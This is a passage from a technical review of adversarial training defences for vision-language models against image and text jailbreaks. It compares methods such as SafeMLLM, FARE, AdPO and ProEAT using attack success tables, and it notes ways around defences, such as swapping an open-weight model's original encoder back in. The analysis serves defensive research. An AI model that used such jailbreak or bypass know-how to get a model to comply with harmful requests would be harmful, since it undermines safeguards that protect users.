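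The language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers. For eight sequences of 576 image tokens each, storing one vector of 4,096 numbers per token at every layer takes about 1.2 GB at 16 bits, or 2.4 GB at 32 bits. Without checkpointing, each layer keeps more than ten such vectors per token, which would take well over 12 GB. The measured difference in memory between the image and embedding versions of the 7B model was 2.6 GB, which suggests that the software used checkpointing or processed the sequences in smaller groups. Either would have limited the increase in memory but made training slower.

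### Shortcuts from image classification

The number of attack steps determines most of the computation, so researchers working on image classifiers tried early on to reduce it. Two well-known methods are "free" and "fast" adversarial training.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed the free method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). A backward pass can compute gradients for the weights and the pixels at the same time, but standard adversarial training uses only one of the two in each pass. The free method uses both, processing the same batch several times in a row. After each pass, it updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. If every batch is repeated eight times, training makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that the weights change after every step of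 the attack, so the model never trains on a perturbation that has had many steps to adapt to one fixed set of weights.

The fast method replaces the attack loop with a single PGD step, long enough to cover much of the permitted range. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that training this way could make classifiers about as robust as training with multi-step PGD, if each step started from a random point.

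They also described a way the method fails, known as catastrophic overfitting, in which a classifier can quickly lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. A single long step works only if the gradient at the starting point is a good guide to the loss further away. But training can bend the loss so sharply around each image that the gradient points in a harmless direction. The training loss is then low, and only a stronger attack reveals the problem. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random starting point did not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting, which became more likely with larger perturbations.

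In the setting of Yin and colleagues, a single attack step would reduce the number of sequences per iteration from 332 to 20. But the method's known weakness makes it poorly suited to jailbreak images. Unconstrained attacks change pixels by much more than the few brightness levels that classifier research usually allows, and the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the loss that far away. A single step may also fail to make the model comply, in which case the training step would mostly train the model on refusals it already gives.

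The free method also saves computation only if the attack step and the training step share one loss, so that a single backward pass can serve both. Yin and colleagues' procedure uses a different loss for each step, so each would need its own backward pass.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) provides some evidence on short attack loops in VLMs. It compares one, three and five attack steps when training a LLaVA-1.5-7B model to caption images and answer questions correctly despite pixel changes of up to 4/255. The model's vision encoder had already gone through large-scale adversarial training. The table gives the model's performance under a much stronger attack at 8/255. The number of passes is calculated by counting one for each attack step and one for the weight update.

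| Attack steps in training | Passes per weight update | Captioning score | Question answering (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 42.7 | 29.8 |

Training with a single step did not collapse, but it produced only about a quarter to a third of the improvement from three steps. Five steps took 50% more compute than three and did slightly worse, though a difference this small could be noise.

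Three attack steps are probably too few for training against jailbreaks, although they would cut the attack loop in Yin and colleagues' setting from 320 sequences to 24, and training with images would no longer be slow. Three steps were enough for Malik and colleagues, but they trained against small perturbations that spoil a correct description, and their model started with a robust encoder. A jailbreak attack has to turn a refusal into agreement, usually with no limit on how much the pixels can change. In the *SecPO* experiments on prompt injection, training with ten attack steps always protected the model better than training with five.

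## Replacing the image with a few token embeddings

A developer can also keep all 40 attack steps but reduce the compute each one takes by removing the image from the attack loop. Yin and colleagues do this in their main method, SafeMLLM. They put eight freely optimised vectors before the harmful request, in place of the image, and eight more after it, in place of a text suffix. The loop then uses no pixels or vision encoder, which made training LLaVA-1.5 four to seven times faster.

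SafeMLLM assumes that a model that has learned to refuse despite the token embeddings will also refuse when an attacker optimises a real image. The reduction in computation is useful only if this assumption holds.

### What eight vectors can stand for

The front vectors come before the request, so they can change how the model represents every word of it, as an image can. The attack updates all sixteen vectors together, using the same loss as the image version. Yin and colleagues call it the contrastive embedding attack.

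The vectors after the request can represent any suffix of eight real tokens, but the vectors before the request cannot represent every image. The training attack has more freedom at each front position, because a vector there can take values that no image token can, but it has only eight such positions in place of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens.

The attention mechanism shows what the smaller number might cost. In each attention head, the model computes for every token t the sum

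Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

over the positions i that the token can attend to. Here vᵢ is a vector computed from position i, and the weight aₜᵢ depends on how well that position matches token t. For one head and one token, a single suitable vector could contribute as much to this sum as all 576 image tokens together. But the weights differ between heads, layers and tokens, and eight vectors cannot in general reproduce all those contributions at once.

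Training may work without an exact reproduction, as long as the vectors push the model into the same compliant state that adversarial images produce. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtracting one direction from the activations removed most of the effect of adversarial images on two models, which gives this idea some support. If all adversarial images work in roughly the same way, a model can learn to resist them from eight vectors. But the training may not protect against any that work differently, and only attacks with real images can show whether it does.

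### Results on six models

Yin and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, then ran six kinds of attack on each. They optimised the white-box attacks against the trained weights. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the six models. R2D2 and CAT train only the language model.

| Attack | No adversarial training | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
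|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (image) | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Corpus-based (image) | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG (text suffix) | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (rewritten request) | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| FigStep (picture of words) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench (picture with keywords) | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

The two image attacks test the assumption directly, because the training attack never included an image. Against SafeMLLM, ImgJP succeeded on 9 of 600 requests and the corpus-based attack on 1 of 240. The 100 harmful requests used in training came from a separate collection, which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote and people checked, so the model had not simply memorised the test requests.

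Six of ImgJP's nine successes were on LLaVA-1.5-7B, two on MiniGPT-4 7B and one on InstructBLIP-7B. Yin and colleagues suggest that the 13B models did better because they have more trainable parameters. That may be right, but the two versions of MiniGPT-4 differ in other ways. The smaller uses LLaMA-2 and represents an image with 64 tokens, while the larger uses an early version of Vicuna and a module that compresses the image to 32 tokens.

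MiniGPT-4 is also an easier test of the substitution, because eight vectors replace only 32 or 64 image tokens there, compared with 576 in LLaVA. The highest remaining success rate, 6%, is on a LLaVA model, as expected if the compression loses information. But the 13B version of LLaVA uses just as many image tokens, and ImgJP never succeeded on it.

The 1.5% average comes from the 2025 version of the paper. An unofficial online summary of the conference version gives less favourable averages for SafeMLLM, 5.17% for ImgJP and 1.25% for the corpus-based attack. If those figures are accurate, the defence is still strong, but image attacks succeed about three times as often as the earlier version reported.

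### Attacks unlike those in training

SafeMLLM also withstood attacks that resemble neither set of vectors. AutoDAN, for example, embeds each request in a longer, readable text instead of adding a suffix. It varies the wording with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful versions. It succeeded on only one of 600 requests. Training on eight suffix vectors could not guarantee this result, which suggests that the models learned something more general than resistance to strange inputs at particular positions.

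The FigStep result is harder to explain. FigStep puts its harmful questions only in the picture, whereas every harmful request in the training data was plain text. The models may have learned to recognise harmful requests in either form, or they may have learned to refuse whenever a picture contains a question, even a harmless one.

MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 questions about images, includes a score for reading text in images, which offers a partial check. Yin and colleagues report that this score hardly changed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 24.0 to 24.1, and rose slightly on the 13B version. A general refusal to answer questions about written text would have lowered the score. But on InstructBLIP-7B it fell from 22.6 to 13.5, so suspicion or a loss of reading ability remains possible for that model.

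None of the tests optimised an image and a text suffix together. Yin and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN without an image to save computation. SafeMLLM may well resist a combined attack, because the attack used in training optimised the front and back vectors jointly.

### Training the language model alone

R2D2 and CAT make the language model robust before the developer attaches the vision encoder, so neither needs any images for its training attacks.

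R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, trains on real text. It keeps a pool of adversarial suffixes, improves some of them with a few steps of GCG in each iteration, and then updates the model to withstand them. Reusing old suffixes saves computation because the search does not start from scratch every time.

CAT replaces the search for tokens with gradient steps on the request's own embeddings, keeping the changes within a bound. It then trains the model to refuse despite these changes, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to help preserve its general abilities. Unlike SafeMLLM, CAT adds no vectors before the request.

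Training a model to refuse despite altered request embeddings could plausibly help against adversarial images, because they alter the model's internal representation of the request in a similar way. However, an image can also affect the answer directly.

The protection carried over better to the two LLaVA models than to MiniGPT-4 13B. On the LLaVA models, CAT reduced ImgJP's success from 75% to 9% and from 59% to 4%, close to SafeMLLM's 6% and 0%. On MiniGPT-4 13B, ImgJP still succeeded on half of the requests. Zhao and colleagues argue that one of the two basic weaknesses of VLMs is that text-based safety mechanisms transfer inadequately to images. The MiniGPT-4 results fit that view much better than the LLaVA results do.

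Comparing CAT with SafeMLLM doesn't isolate the effect of the front vectors, because SafeMLLM differs in other ways, such as training the projector and using questions about images to preserve the model's abilities. Yin and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the 13B models by removing one set of vectors from SafeMLLM and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The table gives ImgJP's success rates in percent.

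| Training | MiniGPT-4 13B | InstructBLIP-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 85 | 59 |
| R2D2 | 33 | 42 | 27 |
| CAT | 50 | 24 | 4 |
| SafeMLLM without front vectors | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| SafeMLLM without back vectors | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SafeMLLM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On InstructBLIP, SafeMLLM did no better than CAT without the front vectors, but ImgJP never succeeded against it when they were included. Vectors placed after the request were a poor substitute, which supports the idea that a stand-in for the image has to come before the request.

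On MiniGPT-4, SafeMLLM did far better than CAT even without front vectors, so most of its advantage there must come from other parts of the procedure. One of these is the contrastive loss; without it, ImgJP succeeded on 23% of requests.

After training, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted nearly all attacks, even without front vectors. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its language model, Vicuna v1.5, which they describe as safety-aligned. The model's existing tendency to refuse cannot alone explain the result, since ImgJP succeeded on 59% of requests before training, but it may have made the model easier to train.

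### Embeddings compared with real images

Yin and colleagues tested the substitution most directly by comparing training on images with training on vectors, which they did only for LLaVA-1.5. ImgJP succeeded on 5% of requests against the 7B model trained on images, 6% against the 7B model trained on vectors, and none against either 13B model.

These results do not differ measurably. With 100 requests, an observed rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because all 100 requests used the same adversarial image, and another optimisation run could have produced a stronger or weaker one. The comparison rules out a large disadvantage for the vectors against this attack, but not a difference of several percentage points.

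LLaVA-1.5-13B was the wrong model for the comparison. In the experiment without front vectors, nothing in the training attack stood in for the image, yet ImgJP still succeeded on only 1% of requests. A result of zero is therefore almost no evidence of how well the vectors imitate an image. InstructBLIP-13B would have been a much better choice because its robustness depended on the front vectors, but Yin and colleagues did not report a version of it trained on images.

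InstructBLIP would also be a demanding test because its image tokens depend on the user's request as well as the picture. A module between its encoder and language model combines the image features with the user's text. SafeMLLM's front vectors are the same for every request in a batch, but they still reduced ImgJP's success from 85% to zero on the 13B version of InstructBLIP.

### Perturbing the hidden layers instead

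Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the input to the vectors inside the language model. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the version for text models in 2024 that Yin and colleagues extended to images. Write h(x) for the vectors that the model has computed from input x up to some layer, and g for the layers that follow. In its general form, LAT solves

min_θ E[ max_δ 𝓛( g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y ) ]

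This is the usual min-max formula, except that the attack adds δ to the representations of the image and words partway through the model, rather than changing the image or words themselves.

LAT is appealing because every attack on the input has to act through these hidden vectors. A developer does not need to know whether an attacker will use pixels, a suffix or a rewritten request, as long as the perturbations in training include the internal changes that the attack would cause. But many perturbations of the hidden vectors correspond to no possible input, so training may be wasted on states that an attacker could never produce.

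Yin and colleagues' version of LAT perturbs the representations at five points in the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack can therefore change 5 × 576 × 4,096 ≈ 11.8 million numbers for the image alone, compared with 65,536 in SafeMLLM's sixteen vectors. Perturbing more numbers brought no visible benefit, since ImgJP's success rates after LAT, 10% on the 7B model and 3% on the 13B model, were no lower than after SafeMLLM.

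A good perturbation may be harder to find when there are more numbers to adjust in the same 40 steps. An experiment with SafeMLLM on MiniGPT-4 13B offers some support for this. Yin and colleagues tried 2, 8, 32 and 64 vectors on each side of the request. Robustness improved with the number of vectors at first but got worse at 64, which they attribute to the greater difficulty of training with so many. They chose eight as a compromise between protection and computation.

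If they are right, using a small number of vectors may train a model better as well as faster, because the software can search a weaker set of possible attacks more effectively than a richer one. Testing this would require longer attack loops for LAT and for the larger numbers of vectors.

### Effects on ordinary answers

SafeMLLM's low attack success rates would mean little if the models refused every request, so its training includes a utility loss to prevent that. Yin and colleagues describe a model trained without this loss, which refused on safety grounds to say how many sinks a bathroom had.

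SafeMLLM with the utility loss did not reduce overall ability on MM-Vet. The total score, averaged over the six models, was 28.1 before adversarial training and 29.3 after SafeMLLM, compared with 27.1 after CAT and 25.4 after R2D2. The small gain may come from the extra training on image questions, or from a change in answer style that the judge, GPT-4-turbo, scores higher.

MM-Vet and the 100 ordinary questions behind the helpfulness ratings were not designed to measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model may answer questions about sinks and ski slopes but decline to explain how to kill a computer process or what a warning label means. A set of these dangerous-sounding requests, like the one Zong and colleagues used to compare LLaVA with Vicuna, would be a better test, but Yin and colleagues do not report results on one for SafeMLLM.

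### Replications and other language models

No independent group appears to have published a replication of SafeMLLM. Others could attempt one, because Yin and colleagues have released trained models, including the 7B version of LLaVA. *E2AT* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different form of adversarial training for VLMs, which jointly optimises defences against image and text attacks.

A replication should include other language models, because all six VLMs in the experiments use LLaMA-2 or a version of Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned LLaMA model. In research on text models, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trained Mistral 7B with settings that had worked for Llama 3 8B. Attacks on the embeddings succeeded much more often on Mistral, both with the paper's own defence and with an existing one, circuit breakers. Settings chosen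 for Mistral might have narrowed the gap, but a developer who applied SafeMLLM's published settings to a different language model would face the same risk.

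## Keeping pixel attacks but training only the vision side, or starting from a robust encoder

SafeMLLM speeds up the attack loop by leaving out the image. A developer can instead keep the image and leave out the language model, which accounts for most of the computation. The attack then searches for pixel changes that disturb the vision encoder's features, and training updates only the encoder. If a perturbation can barely change those features, it should have little effect on the model's answer.

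Researchers developed most of these methods to keep captions and classifications correct under attack. Preventing jailbreaks this way is harder, because a VLM can recognise a picture correctly and still comply with the harmful request that comes with it.

### How training makes features stable

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced an early method, TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2023). CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its features with text embeddings of the possible labels. TeCoA's attack perturbs a picture until its features no longer match the correct label, and training adjusts the encoder until they match again. This training requires labelled images and preserves only the match with the labels, so the features may still change in other ways that matter to a VLM.

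FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), needs neither labels nor text. Write φ for the encoder in training and φ_org for a frozen copy of the original. FARE solves

min_φ E[ max ‖φ(x′) − φ_org(x)‖² ], with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack searches for the permitted image x′ whose features lie furthest from the original features of the clean image x, and training then reduces that distance.

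Let d be the largest distance between the FARE encoder's features for any permitted version of a picture and the original encoder's features for the clean picture. The clean picture is itself a permitted version, so its FARE features lie within d of its original ones. A developer can therefore put a FARE encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. The FARE features of any perturbed version also lie within 2d of the clean picture's FARE features, which limits what an attacker can do. However, PGD only estimates d, and a stronger attack may find a larger value.

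In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) compared such encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained all the robust encoders with a bound of 2/255, then attacked the whole VLM to spoil its captions. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely captions match those written by people. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
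| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | – | – |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | – | – |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 |

FARE reduced the quality of ordinary captions less than TeCoA did and resisted small attacks better. But under attacks at 16/255, the smallest perturbation limit in Qi and colleagues' jailbreak tests, its captions were almost as poor as the undefended model's at 2/255.

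AdPO, which did best, uses FARE's attack but adds a language model to the training step. A small VLM describes each picture twice, once clean and once perturbed. Training makes the clean picture's description more likely for both versions, and the perturbed picture's description less likely for the perturbed version. The language model has only 450 million parameters, which keeps the computation manageable, and the search for pixel changes doesn't use it. Liu and colleagues then moved the trained encoder into the larger LLaVA model.

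Stable features also make it harder to force a particular output, which is closer to what a jailbreak does. Liu and colleagues ran 100 attacks at 4/255, each aiming for one of five false or misleading sentences. All 100 succeeded against the original encoder, 3 against FARE and none against AdPO. But when Malik and colleagues ran similar attacks at 8/255, most succeeded against a FARE encoder that Malik's team had trained with the larger bound of 4/255. They found that AdPO, though better than FARE, had similar limits under their strongest attack.

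### Cheap attack steps, but many images

Each attack step in FARE needs little computation because CLIP's encoder has about 300 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the language model of the small LLaVA, and FARE processes each picture alone instead of in eight sequences with requests and replies. The total computation can still be large because the training uses many images.

Liu and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps per image, for a fair comparison with earlier encoder methods. In each epoch, each of the roughly 1.28 million training images passes through the encoder eleven times, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. That makes about 28 million passes in total. At a resolution of 224 × 224, with 256 patches per image, the encoder processes about 7.2 billion positions.

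At the earlier estimate of 224,000 positions per iteration, a full run of Yin and colleagues' training with images processes about 56 million positions. The language model uses roughly 23 times as much computation per position as the encoder. By this count, FARE training on that schedule takes five to six times as much computation as Yin and colleagues' image version, and about twelve times as much at LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 × 336. The estimate ignores the computation used by attention and differences in hardware efficiency, and it is not a measured runtime.

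Removing the language model reduces the compute needed for each attack step, but it does not guarantee that the whole defence takes less compute. Yin and colleagues make only 250 updates, on 100 harmful requests, because they want to change one behaviour. An encoder has to stay stable on every kind of picture, so training it takes far more examples.

Encoder training doesn't have to be repeated as often, though, as training the language model to refuse, which has to be done for each VLM. One group can train a robust CLIP encoder and publish it, and developers of VLMs built on that version of CLIP can use it without any adversarial training of their own. Developers who choose a different encoder, as many now do, have to repeat the training. Liu and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which do not use CLIP, and had to adapt those models' own encoders.

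### Training the projector

Lu and colleagues started one stage later. In ProEAT, their method from 2025, pixel attacks disturb the image as before, but the training first targets the projector. (*E2AT*, mentioned earlier, is a revised version of this work. The figures below come from the original version.) With φ for the encoder and P for the projector, the loss is the mean squared error between the projected features of the clean and perturbed images:

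𝓛 = mean of ‖P(φ(x + δ)) − P(φ(x))‖²

LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector has about 21 million weights, roughly 0.3% of the model, so updating it takes little memory. The attack loop can still take a lot of compute. Lu and colleagues describe an attack that makes the correct output less likely. If that output is the VLM's answer, the gradient has to pass through the language model at every step. Only an attack on the image features, before or after projection, would avoid this.

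The loss is also zero for a projector that maps every image to the same vectors, so training must include ordinary examples that require the model to use the image. ProEAT combines a normal and an adversarial loss and adjusts the weight of each during training.

A projector can repair only part of the damage. If an attack gives a photograph of a car the same features as a photograph of a dog, the projector cannot recover the car. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector also processes each patch separately, so it cannot use the rest of the picture to correct a damaged patch. It can learn to ignore directions in feature space that attacks use and ordinary pictures do not, but this helps only if such directions exist.

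ProEAT then trains the projector and the language model together on perturbed images and text suffixes. Unlike in FARE, the language model also learns to avoid harmful answers. Lu and colleagues compared the methods on two attacks that use legible pictures. The figures are in percent.

| Model | FigStep success | Success with pictures related to the request | Accuracy on an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
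| LLaVA | 36 | 32 | 55 |
| LLaVA with Robust CLIP | 34 | 25 | 50 |
| LLaVA with ProEAT | 4 | 16 | 53 |

They conclude that training the projector has more impact than training the encoder. The table only weakly supports this, because neither attack uses optimised pixel noise. An encoder with stable features should represent FigStep's written instructions faithfully, so Robust CLIP's small effect on FigStep is expected and is not evidence against it as a defence against noise.

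For the same reason, ProEAT's result is hard to attribute to the projector loss. Matching the features of clean and perturbed pictures does not teach a model to refuse a legible harmful instruction. The fall from 36% to 4% could come from training the language model, or from a change in how well the projector passes on written text. Testing the projector loss alone would show how much it contributes.

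Attacks using related pictures succeeded less often with Robust CLIP, 25% of the time instead of 32%, but this may partly reflect weaker vision. In Malik and colleagues' tests, replacing CLIP with FARE reduced the share of correct answers to questions about text in pictures from 42.9% to 31.0%. A VLM that reads such text poorly is harder to attack with instructions written in a picture, but it is also less useful.

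Lu and colleagues report that, across five attacks and three VLMs, ProEAT beat other defences by an average of 34 percentage points and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1 point. They assume an attacker who can use only the model's public interface, so their results do not show how well the trained model would withstand an attacker who optimises pixels against its final weights.

### Encoders pre-trained on attacks

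FARE fine-tunes an ordinary encoder to make it more robust while keeping its features close to CLIP's. Keeping them close is convenient for developers, but Malik and colleagues argue that it also limits how robust the encoder can become. If CLIP relies on details that small pixel changes can destroy, an encoder that has to reproduce CLIP's features must rely on those details too.

Adversarial pre-training avoids this restriction. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced AdvXL, a family of encoders trained on adversarially perturbed images from web-scale collections of images and captions. The encoders learned to match the perturbed images to their captions, which CLIP's frozen text encoder embedded. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) studied large robust encoders of this kind in VLMs, and *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial pre-training with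 adversarial instruction tuning.

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with several robust encoders, using ordinary training for the projector and the language model. Their strongest attack searched for perturbations that would spoil each output, starting from several reference captions or answers in turn. It then repeated the search at higher numerical precision on the images that had withstood it. The table gives the average captioning score on two datasets and the average percentage of correct answers on four, with and without this attack at 8/255.

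| Encoder | Captioning, no attack | Captioning, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G, pre-trained and then tuned on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, pre-trained only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

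AdvXLCLIP-L did far better than FARE with and without the attack. It has the same architecture as the ordinary CLIP encoder, so a larger network does not explain the advantage. A bigger version scored 100.0 on captioning without an attack, matching ordinary CLIP, and 44.2 under attack.

Malik and colleagues conclude that training on both images and text matters more than scale alone. Some of their evidence supports this, since further training on ImageNet classification made the AdvXL encoders worse. But their example of image-only training failing is ViT-B/16, a small model trained on ImageNet. None of the encoders they put into LLaVA was adversarially trained at web scale on images alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

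A cheaper test helped them choose the encoders. They trained a single linear layer W to map a robust encoder's features φ_r(x) onto CLIP's features for the same picture, making

1 − cos( φ_c(x), W φ_r(x) )

as small as possible, where φ_c is the CLIP encoder. They then used CLIP's text embeddings to classify attacked images. The AdvXL encoders did well, and the encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly, which is also how they ranked inside LLaVA. The test saves a developer from training a whole VLM on an unsuitable encoder. But it may favour AdvXL, whose pre-training already used CLIP's text encoder.

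AdvXL's adversarial pre-training is already done and its weights are public, so others do not have to repeat it. However, its features are not interchangeable with CLIP's, so a developer who wants to use it must train the projector and the language model on the new features. This adds little to the cost of building a new VLM, but it is a substantial expense for someone who wants to protect a finished one. The pre-training also has to be repeated when the field moves to encoders with a different design or much higher resolution.

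### Why an ordinary encoder was not enough

A developer who starts with a robust encoder can still apply adversarial training to the VLM. Malik and colleagues did so during instruction tuning, when LLaVA learns to answer questions and follow instructions about pictures. They used three PGD steps to change each image by up to 4/255 to make the correct answer unlikely. They then trained the projector and language model to give that answer anyway, while keeping the encoder frozen.

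The method failed badly on ordinary CLIP. Without an attack, the captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the share of correct answers fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, both scores stayed close to zero. The captioning score also fell from 9.6 to 3.3 under a weaker attack at 4/255, the bound used in training. Malik and colleagues report that concurrent work found the same failure.

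They attribute this to the fragility of CLIP's features, and one of their measurements supports that explanation. They compared the projected features of clean and adversarial versions of the same pictures. The average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with the robust encoder after adversarial tuning. The CLIP model was being trained to produce correct captions from features that no longer represented the picture well. The easiest way to lower the loss was probably to rely less on the image and guess a typical caption, which would also explain why clean captions became worse.

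Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training helped somewhat.

| Attack | Captioning before tuning | Captioning after | Questions before tuning (%) | Questions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 92.1 | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| Standard, 4/255 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Standard, 8/255 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Strongest, 8/255 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 30.2 |

The gain from tuning was clearest for question answering under the strongest attack, at 4.3 percentage points. Under the standard attack at 4/255, neither average improved, though scores under the stronger attack at that bound did improve on the two datasets with reported results. Without an attack, tuning lowered captioning by 4 points and question answering by 2.5. The choice of encoder mattered far more than the tuning. Replacing FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L had already raised captioning under the strongest attack by 28.5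 points.

Keeping the encoder frozen was also important. When Malik and colleagues let the adversarial tuning change it too, the captioning score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. They suggest that the tuning damaged the robust features from pre-training. Adding attacks to the earlier training stage, in which the projector learns to connect the encoder with the language model, brought no clear benefit, so a developer can skip that computation.

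They report no runtimes. With three attack steps per update, the original training of the 13B LLaVA-1.5 would take about 760 GPU-hours instead of 190. Yin and colleagues' image version takes 18 hours, but it makes far fewer updates.

Adversarial training against jailbreaks can work without robust visual features, which Malik and colleagues call a "strict prerequisite" for adversarial training of VLMs. Yin and colleagues also kept an ordinary CLIP encoder frozen while training LLaVA-1.5 against adversarial images, with no limit on the pixel changes, and ImgJP then succeeded on at most 5% of requests. A model can learn to refuse a harmful request whatever the image features look like, because the refusal depends mainly on the request itself, which is plain text that pixel changes leave intact. A correct caption, by contrast, requires information from the picture, which the attack can destroy.

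### Stable features do not teach refusal

Liu and colleagues tested jailbreaks by giving LLaVA-1.5 the 40 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' experiments and counting the successful attacks. Their tests separate the two effects well because they include results without noise.

| Encoder | Without noise | With adversarial noise, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 14 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| TeCoA | 14 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
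| FARE | 13 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| AdPO | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The noise added 11 successes with the original encoder but only 3 with FARE, so FARE removed most of the attack's effect. Without noise, however, the model complied about as often with FARE as with the original encoder, because FARE's training didn't involve harmful requests. Even if its features were perfectly stable, this model would still comply with about a third of the requests.

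AdPO's training also contained no harmful requests, so its lower figure without noise needs another explanation. The new encoder may have changed how the language model responds in general, or the difference of six requests may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues caution that their tests may overestimate the protection.

Malik and colleagues tested larger perturbations and counted toxic outputs under white-box attack. None of their models had any training against jailbreaks.

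| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

With FARE, the model produced half as many toxic outputs as with ordinary CLIP under perturbations of 16/255, but more under perturbations of 128/255. AdvXLCLIP-L still halved the number at 128/255. Adding adversarial tuning reduced the counts by only 4% to 10%. The ordinary model's count varied by more than that between attacks, and was lower at 64/255 than at 16/255.

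They give no counts for ordinary pictures, so it is unclear how many of the remaining outputs the attacks caused. Toxicity is also an indirect measure of jailbreaking, as in Qi and colleagues' automated test. Still, the results show that robustness learned from captions and questions partly carries over to attacks meant to produce toxic text, and that it can hold against perturbations well beyond the 4/255 bound used in the adversarial tuning.

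FARE trains an encoder to keep its features stable only for images close to a given picture, so the defence may not hold against an unconstrained attack. Users of an open-weight model can also remove the defence. Because a FARE encoder's features stay close to CLIP's, the original CLIP encoder should still work with the model, and an attacker could put it back and optimise an image against that version.

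Lu and colleagues found that a robust encoder also has almost no effect on text jailbreaks. To make the model refuse, a developer has to train the language model, as SafeMLLM and ProEAT's joint training do. A robust encoder might make that training easier by limiting how much an image can influence the language model, but neither Malik and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested the combination.

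## How to tell whether the robustness is real

When an attack fails against a defended model, the model may have lost the weakness, or the attack may not have found it. A success rate alone cannot separate these explanations. Write ASR_a for the success rate of one particular attack a. An attacker can choose the best attack available, so the model's real vulnerability is

max_a ASR_a

Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, every measured rate is at or below this maximum. If an attack succeeds on 2% of requests, the model withstands at most 98% of them, and possibly far fewer. In Cui and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen2-VL-7B withstood the corpus-based image but not an attack that optimised image and text together.

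### Adaptive attacks and hidden gradients

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Running a standard attack against the defended model's weights is a harder test than reusing images made for the undefended model. An adaptive attacker goes further by changing the loss or the search to suit the defence.

This matters most when a defence causes gradient masking, where it hides the gradient an attacker would follow but leaves the harmful inputs in place. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the model processes it. Values of 0.50 and 0.51 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD, the standard attack, then has no direction to follow and never changes the image. But a bound of 16/255 lets the attacker raise the value from 0.50 to 0.56, which the defence rounds to 0.6, so the attacker can still change what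 the model receives.

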